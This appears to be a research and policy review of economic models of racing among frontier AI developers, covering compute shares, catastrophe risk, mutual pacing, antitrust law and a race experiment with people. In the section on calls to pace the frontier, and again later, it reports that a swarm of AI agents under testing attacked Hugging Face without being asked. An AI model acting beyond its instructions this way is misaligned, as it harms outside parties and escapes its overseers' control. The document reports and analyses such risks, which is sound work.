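These models show why rivals hurry, but they do not measure how much faster they go than they would under a common rule. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to quantify the difference. Gan models the "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

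Each of three developers owns computing power, or compute, that doubles every six months. It divides this compute among customers, research that makes its AI more capable, and safety research. At full speed, it devotes 50 percent to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers, and the takeoff lasts 18 months. Progress accelerates because more capable AI helps with the research, so the first half of the gain in capability takes about 15 months and the second half about three.

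Slowing research delays the end of the takeoff by less than one might expect. If x is the share of compute that goes to capability research and T the length of the takeoff in months, Gan's numbers give

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/x)

Halving x from 50 to 25 percent adds only four months to the takeoff, because a slower developer has more compute by the time it reaches each later stage. With x at 0.06 percent, the takeoff still ends after 69 months. By then compute has grown almost 3,000-fold, so 0.06 percent of it is more than all the compute the developer owned at the start.

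Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, that makes every later stage less dangerous. The monthly danger of a catastrophe, such as losing control of an AI, is

hazard = (danger of running the current AI + danger of advancing it) × e^(−S)

Advancing faster is more dangerous because a developer is training systems whose properties nobody yet knows. A year of safety research at the 5 percent share adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard at every later stage to 36 percent of what it would otherwise be. Delay lets the developer reach each stage knowing more about safety, but the developer also spends longer at each stage exposed to the danger of running the AI it already has. With Gan's numbers, the benefit of the added knowledge outweighs the harm from longer exposure. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only add danger, and developers would not slow down, whether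 they were racing or bound by a common rule.

At full speed, the cumulative hazard over the takeoff is 1.39, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−1.39), or 75 percent.

### Two reasons to go too fast

A catastrophe destroys all three developers' businesses, whoever causes it. If no catastrophe occurs, one of them wins a commercial prize, and arriving early improves the odds of winning it. A developer a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 percent chance, compared with one in three if all three are level.

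Suppose one of the three developers, at the racing pace, considers taking a month longer. The lower hazard would raise its expected payoff by about 2.75 percent. But waiting would lower the payoff by 0.25 percent, because the developer values later income less, and worse odds of winning the prize would lower it by another 2.5 percent. These effects cancel out, so it stays at the racing pace. If all three took a month longer, each would gain 8.25 percent from the lower hazard and lose only the 0.25 percent from waiting, since their odds against each other would not change.

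The developer that slows down alone has two reasons to regret it. It damages its own odds in the contest, and two thirds of the protection it provides goes to its rivals. When it speeds up instead, two thirds of the added expected loss falls on them, which Gan calls the hazard externality. With N developers, a developer slows down only if the value of a month, meaning the cumulative hazard that an extra month removes when all take it, is greater than

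Nr + κ(N − 1)g

Here r is the monthly loss from waiting (0.25 percent), κ measures how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and g (π in Gan's notation) is the prize's share of everything the developers have at stake. With κ at 0.075 and g at one half, the formula gives 8.25 percent, of which 7.5 percentage points come from the contest. Under a common rule, the threshold is just r. Gan defines this rule as the single research share that maximises the three developers' combined payoff.

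| | Research share | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They compete for the prize, but each bears all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed does not affect who wins, but each bears a third of the hazard it adds | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

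Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the hazard externality closes only 39 percent. Gan's average over both orders is 65 percent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that ignores most of the danger it creates is also more willing to run that danger for a prize.

Adding developers strengthens both forces. Two developers would put 11 percent of their compute into capability research, with a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. Four or five would put in all the compute not reserved for safety, with an 81 percent chance. These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given pace does not depend on the number of developers. If each new developer adds its own hazard, the share of compute put into capability research can fall as the industry grows, but total risk still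 rises in the cases Gan calculates. Because Gan, unlike Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, lets every new developer bring its own compute, adding developers tends to increase the danger under either assumption about hazard.

### Lone restraint, shared findings and audits

If one developer cuts capability research to the common rule's 0.06 percent, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is just over a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. By Gan's formula, the restrained developer's chance of winning the prize drops from a third to about 1 percent. A pledge by all three would face the same difficulty, because each would gain by speeding up again once the others had slowed.

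UChicago Harris reports a more hopeful result from the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which a credible promise by one firm leads its rivals to slow down, and this can leave all of them better off. In Gan's model, rivals do not always respond that way. When one of three developers slows slightly, the others follow only if the prize is worth more than three times what each developer has at stake apart from it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. Gan's baseline sets the prize at exactly three times that stake, so even whether rivals slow down or speed up depends on a ratio that nobody has measured.

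Developers would slow down without a speed limit if they shared all their capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead. The hazard externality would also disappear. A developer's research would slightly speed up the whole industry, bringing forward its own income and the shared danger in the same proportion, so it would have no private head start to weigh against the danger. Easy copying, which discourages safety research, would therefore also discourage haste. In Gan's model, developers then choose the same pace that the common rule would set.

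In practice, publication would be delayed and developers would keep some work private, which would restore part of the advantage of speed. Foreign rivals could also read the findings. Gan leaves these rivals out, though they are probably the strongest reason for a government to hesitate.

In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they promised safety controls and audits but set no limit on speed. To estimate how much audits could help, Gan supposes that every developer raises its safety share from 5 to 25 percent. In the model, developers then race harder because better safety reduces the value of waiting, but the chance of catastrophe still falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. A common rule with the same safety share would reduce it to 4.1 percent.

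Audits could instead make safety research more productive. A 25 percent improvement would reduce the risk to 63 percent if developers kept their old pace, but they speed up, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tries, this speedup cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the benefit.

The comparison with 4.1 percent makes audits look weaker than they are. A rule that can delay AI by at most a year leaves a 47 percent risk at the ordinary safety share. Raising the safety share fivefold with no speed limit achieves about three quarters of that reduction. However, the Accord does not require that increase in safety research.

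The 53.6 percent may also be too high, because developers in that case put 75 percent of their compute into capability research and 25 percent into safety, leaving none for customers. They can do this only because Gan leaves sales during the takeoff out of their payoffs. Real developers need revenue and would presumably keep some compute for customers, as they would in the cases with four or five developers.

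### How much depends on the inputs

Gan takes the scenario's starting numbers (18 months, 75 percent and three companies) from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026 by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group offers the numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about them. It also estimates that regulation could reduce the risk to 40 percent. Gan uses that figure to calculate how much a year's pause would help, although the group had a more flexible kind of regulation in mind.

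Gan also assumes that racing developers put half their compute into capability research, and then chooses κ, the strength of the contest, to make that share an equilibrium. At that pace an extra month is worth 8.25 percent. Discounting and the hazard externality explain only 0.75 percentage points of this, so the contest must account for the other 7.5. As Gan acknowledges, the contest's large role is therefore partly built into the assumptions. The calculation shows that developers who know they face a 75 percent risk must be under some strong pressure to race, but it cannot show that the pressure comes from a commercial prize.

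Developers might think the risk is lower. When Gan sets the full-speed risk below 11.8 percent, discounting and the hazard externality are enough to push developers past a 50 percent research share without the contest. Surveys of AI researchers, which ask a broader question, give medians of 5 to 10 percent. Developers who shared that view would race hard even with no prize for coming first. A common rule would still slow them somewhat, because of the hazard externality. At a risk of 10 percent, an extra month taken by everyone brings a gain of 0.63 percent and a loss of 0.25 percent.

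Gan recalculates the results for a full-speed risk of 25 percent.

| | Risk at full speed 75% | Risk at full speed 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Research share under the common rule | 0.06% | 0.72% |
| Value of a month at the racing pace | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Gap closed by the contest if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Gap closed by the contest if removed second | 39% | 20% |
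| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

With a lower estimate of the danger, the common rule still removes most of the risk, but it reduces it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. On average, the hazard externality then explains more of the gap than the contest does. The lower estimate therefore weakens the argument for slowing everyone down less than it weakens the claim that the contest is the main source of temptation.

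The result is also sensitive to κ. If an early arrival improved a developer's odds half as strongly, the research share would fall from 50 to 8 percent and the risk from 75 to 49 percent, nearly as much as under a common rule with a one-year limit. Policies that made it easier for customers to switch to a later product might therefore reduce some of the risk that a speed limit would. Gan does not examine such policies, but mentions switching as one reason the first developer to arrive may not win.

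Other inputs matter less. With a takeoff of 36 months instead of 18, the common rule leaves a 4 percent risk, and removing the contest first still closes over 90 percent of the gap. With a takeoff shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes a 50 percent research share an equilibrium. If κ keeps its original value, developers race even faster. All the calculations assume that each developer picks one research share and keeps to it, so no developer can respond when a rival pulls ahead.

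Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can cause premature deployment, especially when firms' technologies are alike. But rivalry may also slow some developers, because firms may hold back to learn from a rival's experience at the rival's expense. A speed limit would not address this second problem.

### What a common rule could require

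Gan's common rule maximises the developers' own payoffs. A regulator would also have to weigh the effects on other people, including the deaths and poverty a catastrophe would cause, which would favour a slower pace, and the benefits of earlier AI, which would favour a faster one. It would then need a limit that inspectors could check.

AI Futures Project proposes several rules that would bind all developers. The simplest is a temporary pause during which developers use all their compute to serve customers. A longer-lasting rule would reserve at least 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for capability research. In Gan's model, holding all three developers to that 5 percent lowers the risk to 40 percent, even without the extra safety research.

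Auditors might struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so developers would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A developer that used this share to make its AI more capable would then pay the full cost of work that benefits its rivals.

A fixed share has the drawback of slowing development mostly in its early stages. AI Futures Project thinks time is most valuable late in the takeoff, when AI is more dangerous and can also help more with safety research. By Gan's numbers, too, the danger is concentrated late, with three quarters of the hazard at full speed coming in the last three months. AI Futures Project therefore considers a cap on risk the best rule if a government can carry it out well. Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the company would have to stay below a limit of, for example, 1 percent a month. It could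 go faster whenever it could show that doing so was safe. Compute shares are cruder but harder to abuse. Under a risk cap, companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a hostile government could use a subjective estimate to punish a company it disliked.

The usual objection to any American rule is that China would win the race. AI Futures Project estimates that the American lead is four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and algorithms. An American rule could therefore provide about a year of extra time, which in Gan's model corresponds to the 30-month takeoff and the 47 percent risk. The 69-month takeoff would require China and other countries to slow down as well.

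Developers could try to agree on a limit without waiting for a law, but competition authorities might object. Gan suggests treating agreements on research speed and safety standards differently from agreements on prices or output, but concedes that the model does not prove an exemption harmless. Under any limit, whether agreed or imposed, developers still compete for the same prize, so one that secretly speeds up improves its odds of winning it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that the temptation to do so grows with the time it takes rivals to see what a developer has built internally.

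## Restraint that rival developers sustain by themselves

Even without a binding rule, a developer might slow down because it expects its rivals to do the same, and stay slow because it expects them to speed up again if it cheats. A disaster that ended every developer's profits would give all of them a reason to keep to such an arrangement, even with no government to enforce it. The case for one binding rule does not account for this possibility, because it is based on the assumption that a developer that slows down alone will lose ground.

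### What makes rivals likelier to cooperate

Askell and colleagues name five factors that make cooperation between developers likelier. Each corresponds to one quantity in a developer's decision. If the developer thinks its rival will be safe with probability p, safe development is the better choice when

p × (both safe) + (1 − p) × (only it is safe) > p × (only the rival is safe) + (1 − p) × (neither is safe)

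The brackets stand for the developer's own payoff in each case.

| Factor | What it means for the comparison |
|---|---|
| High trust | p is high |
| Shared upside | Both gain a lot when both are safe |
| Low exposure | A safe developer loses little to an unsafe rival |
| Low advantage | An unsafe developer gains little over a safe rival |
| Shared downside | Both lose a lot when neither is safe |

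The factors depend on one another. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, an unsafe developer gets 1 more whatever its rival does, so trust makes no difference. Suppose now that one unsafe developer is enough to cause a disaster, and that this risk lowers each developer's payoff by 2 on average. Two safe developers still get 3 each, but one that undercuts a safe rival now gets 2 instead of 4, so it does better by being safe. Against an unsafe rival, safety is still the worse choice (−1 versus 0), because the danger is there either way. The shared danger makes this an assurance game, in which each developer's best choice depends on whether it trusts its rival to be safe.

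Askell and colleagues therefore recommend doing joint research, increasing outside oversight and correcting mistaken beliefs about rivals. A developer that wrongly thinks everyone else is racing has a reason to race too.

### The calls to pace the frontier

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help pace the automation of AI development, according to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). Their statement acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive made a fuller proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argues for slowing down because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents, without being asked to, had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and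 models.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments seek an agreement that includes authoritarian states. In Askell and colleagues' terms, the evaluators would raise trust and the joint limits would reduce exposure. Amodei expects the companies to lose no commercial advantage by coordinating their pace, and thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

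Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support the same day, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour, because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. Like the earlier argument about paying customers, this doesn't account for danger to people other than the customers.

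Critics suspect a different motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race makes the risks worse but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicts that heavy regulation would crush new companies, which can't afford compliance as easily as established ones. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, called the request for an antitrust exemption a pretext for building a cartel.

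This kind of restraint can last only if the companies profit from it, so their profiting is not an objection to it. Profit from avoiding a disaster comes with a benefit to outsiders, but profit from keeping newcomers out harms them. A voluntary pact has little power to keep newcomers out, and a newcomer that raced ahead could undo it. Amodei calls regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method, because it would cover those unwilling to cooperate. His full plan therefore goes well beyond restraint that rivals sustain by themselves.

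### A race against a safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which Fudenberg and Koh finished twelve days after Amodei's essay, models when two profit-maximising firms would hold themselves to a safe pace.

1. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, so a year of racing adds 1.
2. A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. It represents the state of safety research, or how well institutions have prepared. The firms cannot change it.
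3. While the more capable firm is at or below the threshold, there is no risk. Once it passes the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard stays the same or grows as the distance increases.
4. A disaster ends both firms' profits permanently. Until then, each firm's profit is e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability).

Here α measures how much a firm's own capability raises its profit, and β how much its rival's capability lowers it. The model assumes that α is larger than β, so both firms' profits grow when they advance together. If both race, profits grow at the rate α − β. If both pace, meaning they advance exactly along the threshold, profits grow at the slower rate g(α − β), but there is no risk.

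Suppose the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ, and firms discount future profits at the rate r. For two firms level with each other on the threshold, each year's worth of current profit then makes a firm worth

pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing: 1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right side is the growth both firms give up by pacing. If α − β is 0.04 and g is 0.5, profits grow at 4 percent a year under racing and 2 percent under pacing, so the hazard has to be at least 2 percent a year. With a discount rate of 10 percent and a hazard of 2 percent, racing and pacing are each worth 12.5 times current annual profit. At a hazard of 3 percent, racing is worth only 11.1 times current annual profit. When the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an effective hazard, the constant hazard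 that would give racing the same value.

Growth of 4 percent a year is modest for a young industry. If α − β were 0.4, the required hazard would be 20 percent a year. The firms also consider only their own profits. In the first example, a constant hazard of 1.9 percent a year is slightly too low to make pacing more profitable than racing, so the firms would race, and the chance of a disaster within 20 years would be 32 percent. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find restraint easier if they cared about the wider losses.

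The model also leaves out the commercial motive that critics suspect. Its two firms can gain only safety by slowing down together. They lose growth, save no money because development has no direct cost, and have no third firm to exclude. Real developers spend enormous sums on training, and a joint slowdown would let them spend less. If β were larger than α, advancing together would lower both firms' profits, and they would want to slow down even if AI were harmless.

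### When racing and pacing are equilibria

Two firms can both prefer pacing and still race. Fudenberg and Koh work out what the firms will do by looking for equilibria in which each firm's speed depends only on the firms' current positions and the threshold, and neither firm can gain by deviating at any position, including those where one firm is ahead. These equilibria have two cutoffs, and the lower one is the same expression as the payoff condition. The percentages in the table assume that g is 0.5, α is 0.10 and β is 0.06.

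| Effective hazard | With these numbers | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 2% | Racing |
| Between the cutoffs | 2% to 5% | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 5% | Pacing |

Below the lower cutoff, pacing cannot last. The danger depends only on the more capable firm, so a firm that breaks away faces the same hazard as if both had raced, and it earns at least as much. Above the lower cutoff, pacing can last because a rival immediately races after any firm that pulls ahead. The firm that pulled ahead can't build a lead, so it gets only a joint race, which is worth less than pacing.

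The higher cutoff applies to a leader whose rival races no matter what. If this leader briefly slows to the pace of the threshold, it avoids the hazard λ but gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. If the rival slowed too, its lower capability would restore (1 − g)β of that growth. The leader therefore loses more profit by slowing alone than by slowing with its rival, and slowing alone is worthwhile only when the hazard is above 5 percent.

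The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β, or 3 percentage points here. The more a firm's advance reduces its rival's profits, the wider the range of risk in which both can be stuck in a race that neither wants. If α were 0.30 and β were 0.26, joint growth would be the same, but racing would remain an equilibrium up to a hazard of 15 percent.

In this middle range, as in an assurance game, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a leader on the threshold facing a rival that always races gets 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up. This small loss is enough to deter a leader that expects its rival to keep racing. If the rival would also slow down once it caught up, slowing down first leads to permanent safety.

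Restraint also has to start early enough. Capability above the threshold stays dangerous during a pause, so firms far above it would bear both the risk and the lost growth while they waited. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 3 percent, two evenly matched firms would pause only if safety could catch up within about 2.6 years.

Even firms that cooperate do not necessarily choose safety. Fudenberg and Koh show that when two firms can base their choices on the full history of play, and the discount rate plus the hazard is less than α, some arrangements are more profitable for both firms than pacing. In these arrangements, the firms take turns developing above the threshold, and each accepts some danger in return for its own turn.

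### Capabilities that rivals cannot see

So far each firm has seen immediately what the other was doing, but a real developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, L, between building a capability and deploying it, and assume that rivals see only what a firm has deployed. A firm that cheats can now race for the whole lag before its rival reacts. By then it leads by (1 − g)L, and it keeps that lead even if the rival races from then on.

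The next table shows the longest lag at which pacing can survive, given the same numbers as before and a constant hazard above the threshold.

| Hazard per year | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | Pacing impossible |
| 2.1% | 5 months |
| 2.5% | 2.2 years |
| 3% | 4.8 years |
| 5% or more | Any |

A lag of a few months in noticing cheating looks harmless here unless the hazard is close to the lower cutoff, but this result assumes slow growth. If the discount rate, the hazard and both profit effects were ten times as large, every lag in the table would be a tenth as long. With a hazard of 30 percent a year, pacing would then break down if rivals took more than about six months to notice cheating.

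When rival firms start level and work in secret, racing is always an equilibrium, however high the hazard. If one firm slows down while the other races, the danger stays the same because it depends only on the racing firm's capability.

In the model, only deployed capabilities cause disasters, so it may understate the problem. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested, and about 95 percent of them ran an internal research model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Hidden work can therefore be dangerous before any rival can see it. Musk's version of pacing would add to the secrecy. He said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a product protects people from its misuse, but it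 also lengthens the lag before rivals can see what a company has developed.

Fudenberg and Koh mention embedded evaluators because they could shorten the lag by reporting internal progress before deployment. Their advice conflicts with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that teams take more risks when they can see one another's skill. Those teams choose their level of safety only once, so they can use the information only to work out how much safety they must give up to win. Firms that can respond later can also use it to detect a rival that is cheating.

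### Why Gan's developers do not restrain one another

In Gan's model, each developer picks one research share for the whole takeoff. A developer would therefore break a pledge to slow down, because it could count on its rivals to stay slow. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that speeds up has to expect a race.

To see how much this matters, suppose the firms on the threshold had to choose one speed for good. A firm that raced while its rival paced would then extend its lead forever. With the numbers used above, pacing would be an equilibrium only at a hazard of at least 5 percent, instead of 2 percent, and racing would be an equilibrium at any hazard. A permanent choice is equivalent to a lag that never ends, so Gan's assumption amounts to an extreme case of hidden capabilities.

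The models also differ in whether the race ends and whether any pace is safe. Gan's race ends with a prize for the winner, and a threat to race later has little force just before the end, when most of the danger arises. Han and colleagues similarly found that their conditionally safe developers did much better in a very long race than in a short one. The race along the threshold has no end, so developers always have future profit to protect. It also allows a pace that carries no risk, while Gan's developers face some danger however slowly they go.

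Better safety work appears to have opposite effects in the two models. It leads developers to race harder in Gan's model, whereas in the other a faster-rising threshold makes the two firms more willing to pace, because they give up less growth by keeping to a safe pace. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75 in the example, the hazard needed for pacing falls from 2 to 1 percent. But safety work that only reduced the hazard above the threshold would have the effect Gan describes. Cutting that hazard from 3 to 1.5 percent, with g still at 0.5, would make pacing impossible and leave the firms racing. The kind of safety research that developers do may therefore matter as much as the amount.

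To decide between the two sets of assumptions, it would help to know how long developers take to learn what their rivals have built, compared with how long they need to change course. Embedded evaluators could record when a capability first appeared inside a company and when rivals found out. Gan's fixed shares are a fair approximation if developers commit their computing power to training runs and research programmes many months ahead, but the responsive model fits better if they can move it between research and customers within weeks.

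Evidence of how developers react when a rival changes pace would also help. Several companies slowing down after the same frightening incident would prove little, because each might have done so anyway. A better test would be a slowdown whose cause affects only one company, such as a delayed data centre. It would support the hope of mutual restraint if rivals that noticed the slowdown eased off, and count against it if they kept going or sped up. Records of whether customers stay with the first company to offer a capability would show how close the race is to winner-take-all.

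### Whether competition law allows it

The main American competition statute, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. If an agreement's only purpose is to restrict output, courts condemn it without examining its effects. They weigh the benefits and harms of most other agreements. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat an agreement on the pace of development as a restriction on output, and that a safety justification would then be unlikely to save it. Companies would be in a better legal position if they funded safety research together and each decided its own timetable.

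Lawyers disagree about whether antitrust law allows rival developers to make agreements on pacing. Clubic reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output and that the law protects such agreements. An anonymous expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) doubts that courts may weigh other kinds of benefit against harm to competition, and cites a 1978 Supreme Court ruling against a society of engineers that had defended its ban on competitive bidding as a protection for public safety.

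Competition law can also protect safety by punishing companies that agree to limit it. The European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they had worked together on technology for cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI developers who agreed not to exceed a common safety standard might face a similar charge.

The restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model needs no agreement, since each firm watches the other and acts in its own interest. American law generally permits restraint of this kind. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), even the subscribers who sued these companies on September 18 over an alleged pact to slow development do not object to a company slowing down by its own decision.

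In the middle range of risk, however, rivals have to expect pacing from one another, and the obvious way to create that expectation is to talk. The lawsuit relies on the public statements of September 12 as its main evidence of a conspiracy. If a chief executive says "we will slow down if you do," that statement may move the industry from one equilibrium to the other, but it may also be the statement most useful to a plaintiff.

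Sharing information about internal capabilities can also create antitrust risk. Exchanging technical details of threats and weaknesses is relatively safe, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, but discussing model capabilities, release dates and investment in training is riskier. Passing the information through a third party may not reduce the risk. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a claim against Atlantic City casinos that had allegedly fed private data into shared pricing software, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). An evaluator that privately told each developer how far its rivals had got might be compared to that software. Publishing the findings would probably carry less antitrust risk, though it would also inform foreign competitors.

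Developers may avoid cooperation that the law allows because they fear breaking it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that this can happen with joint safety tests, the sharing of incident reports and agreements to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold, and proposes official guidance or new legislation. Companies had little guidance in 2026 because in December 2024 the government had withdrawn its guidelines on collaboration between competitors. *The "Safety" Cartel* reports that it had not replaced them by July 2026.

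Amodei asked for a narrow waiver covering certain safety discussions, while Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The term "moat-digging" comes from Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who was suspicious of combining regulation with an exemption. Stanley Woodward, head of the antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for safety work and offered to meet any developer with a concern.

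Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted also opposed an exemption, and several favoured guidance. One recalled a long history of industries using safety as cover for standards that harmed competition. Guidance would make joint testing and incident reports less risky, but it would bind only the agencies that issued it. A court might find the guidance persuasive, Mondaq notes, but private plaintiffs could still sue.

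## Experiments with people and language models

The case for mutual restraint assumes that developers react to what their rivals do. The other remedies assume that developers, users or regulators respond to incentives. A few experiments have tested these assumptions in games about AI safety, with paid volunteers or language models in place of firms.

### A race between two people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them at random. Each person played a company in a technology race with the following rules.

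1. In each round, both players choose safe or unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe development moves a player forward one step, and unsafe development one and a half.
2. Each round also pays a small sum. Two safe players get 1 unit each and two unsafe players get 2 each. If they choose differently, the unsafe player gets 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.
3. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average.
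4. The player who is further ahead at the end wins 100 units, worth £2. Players who are level share the prize.
5. A winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk is the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions, neither of which held. They expected people to choose safety more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent. They also expected a person's taste for risk, measured with a separate gamble, to predict that person's choices.

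They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 people. These exploratory findings are weaker evidence, because searching through enough patterns will usually turn up some by chance. Each p-value in the table is the probability of a pattern at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect.

| Comparison | Result | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum risk of 90% versus 60% | 56% of choices unsafe in both groups | Preregistered; no difference |
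| Taste for risk | No clear relation to unsafe choices | Preregistered; no effect found |
| Maximum risk of 10% versus the higher levels | 64% unsafe versus 56% | Group added later; p between 0.01 and 0.05 |
| Rival was unsafe in the last round | Odds of an unsafe choice 1.8 times as high | Exploratory; p = 0.002 |
| Player is one step behind | Odds 1.3 times as high | Exploratory; p = 0.048 |
| Player was unsafe in the first round | Odds 1.2 times as high | Exploratory; p between 0.05 and 0.1 |

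The link with the rival's last move is the best supported of the exploratory findings. For players who had just been safe themselves, the coefficient of 0.607 means that someone who would otherwise have an even chance of choosing unsafe development does so about 65 percent of the time. In Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered model, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, with a p-value of 0.057. They caution that each choice depends on everything both players have done before, so these associations do not isolate the effect of a single move.

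The finding in the paper's title is less secure. Players who fell behind made more unsafe choices mainly when both players had just been safe, and the p-value rose to 0.113 when the analysis left out first-round choices. Among players who had just been unsafe, the estimated pattern was reversed, with those who were ahead slightly more likely to be unsafe again.

The 10 percent group is hard to compare with the others because Fernández Domingos and Han added it after seeing the first results. About 69 percent of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The difference in unsafe choices was not significant in an analysis that accounted for nationality and paired players' influence on each other.

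People who react to a rival's last move resemble the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model more than the developers in Gan's, who never adjust their pace. But people responded to payoffs much less sharply than the evolutionary models often assume. With fairly strong selection (β = 2), Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model of their own game predicts nearly all choices will be unsafe at a maximum risk of 60 percent and hardly any at 90 percent, whereas people behaved the same at both levels.

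The model came closest to the human results with β at 0.01, where an actor copies someone who earns 10 units more only 52.5 percent of the time. The participants could not see how other pairs were doing, so this figure reflects how unpredictable their choices were, not how readily people imitate success. That unpredictability is still a reason to distrust predictions that a population will spend 99 percent of its time in one state.

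### What the payoffs rewarded

In a single round of this game, two unsafe players do better than two safe ones, so individual and shared interests don't conflict. Only the risk of a setback can create a dilemma. Over nine rounds, two players who are always safe get 59 units each, which is half the prize plus 9. Two who are always unsafe average 68(1 − p) each, where p is the maximum risk. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that mutual safety is therefore better only when p is above about 13 percent. At 10 percent, both players do better if both are unsafe.

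The next table shows a player's average payoff in a nine-round race.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always unsafe against a safe rival | Unsafe once against a safe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 99 |

The last column may explain why people were no safer when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. Against a rival who is always safe, a single unsafe choice wins the whole prize. In a nine-round race, that choice carries a risk of only 10 percent even at the 90 percent maximum. The incentive to make one unsafe choice was therefore almost the same in both groups, so their similar results do not prove that people ignore risk.

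Because only winners can suffer a setback, a player who is sure to lose can choose unsafe development without any risk and earn more in every round. If the maximum risk is 90 percent and the rival is always unsafe, a player who is also always unsafe averages 7 units. A player who is safe in the first round and unsafe afterwards stays half a step behind and gets about 17. Fernández Domingos and Han attribute unsafe choices by trailing players to a fear of falling behind, but some of those choices may have come from this calculation. In a real race, unlike in the game, a developer in second place can still cause a disaster.

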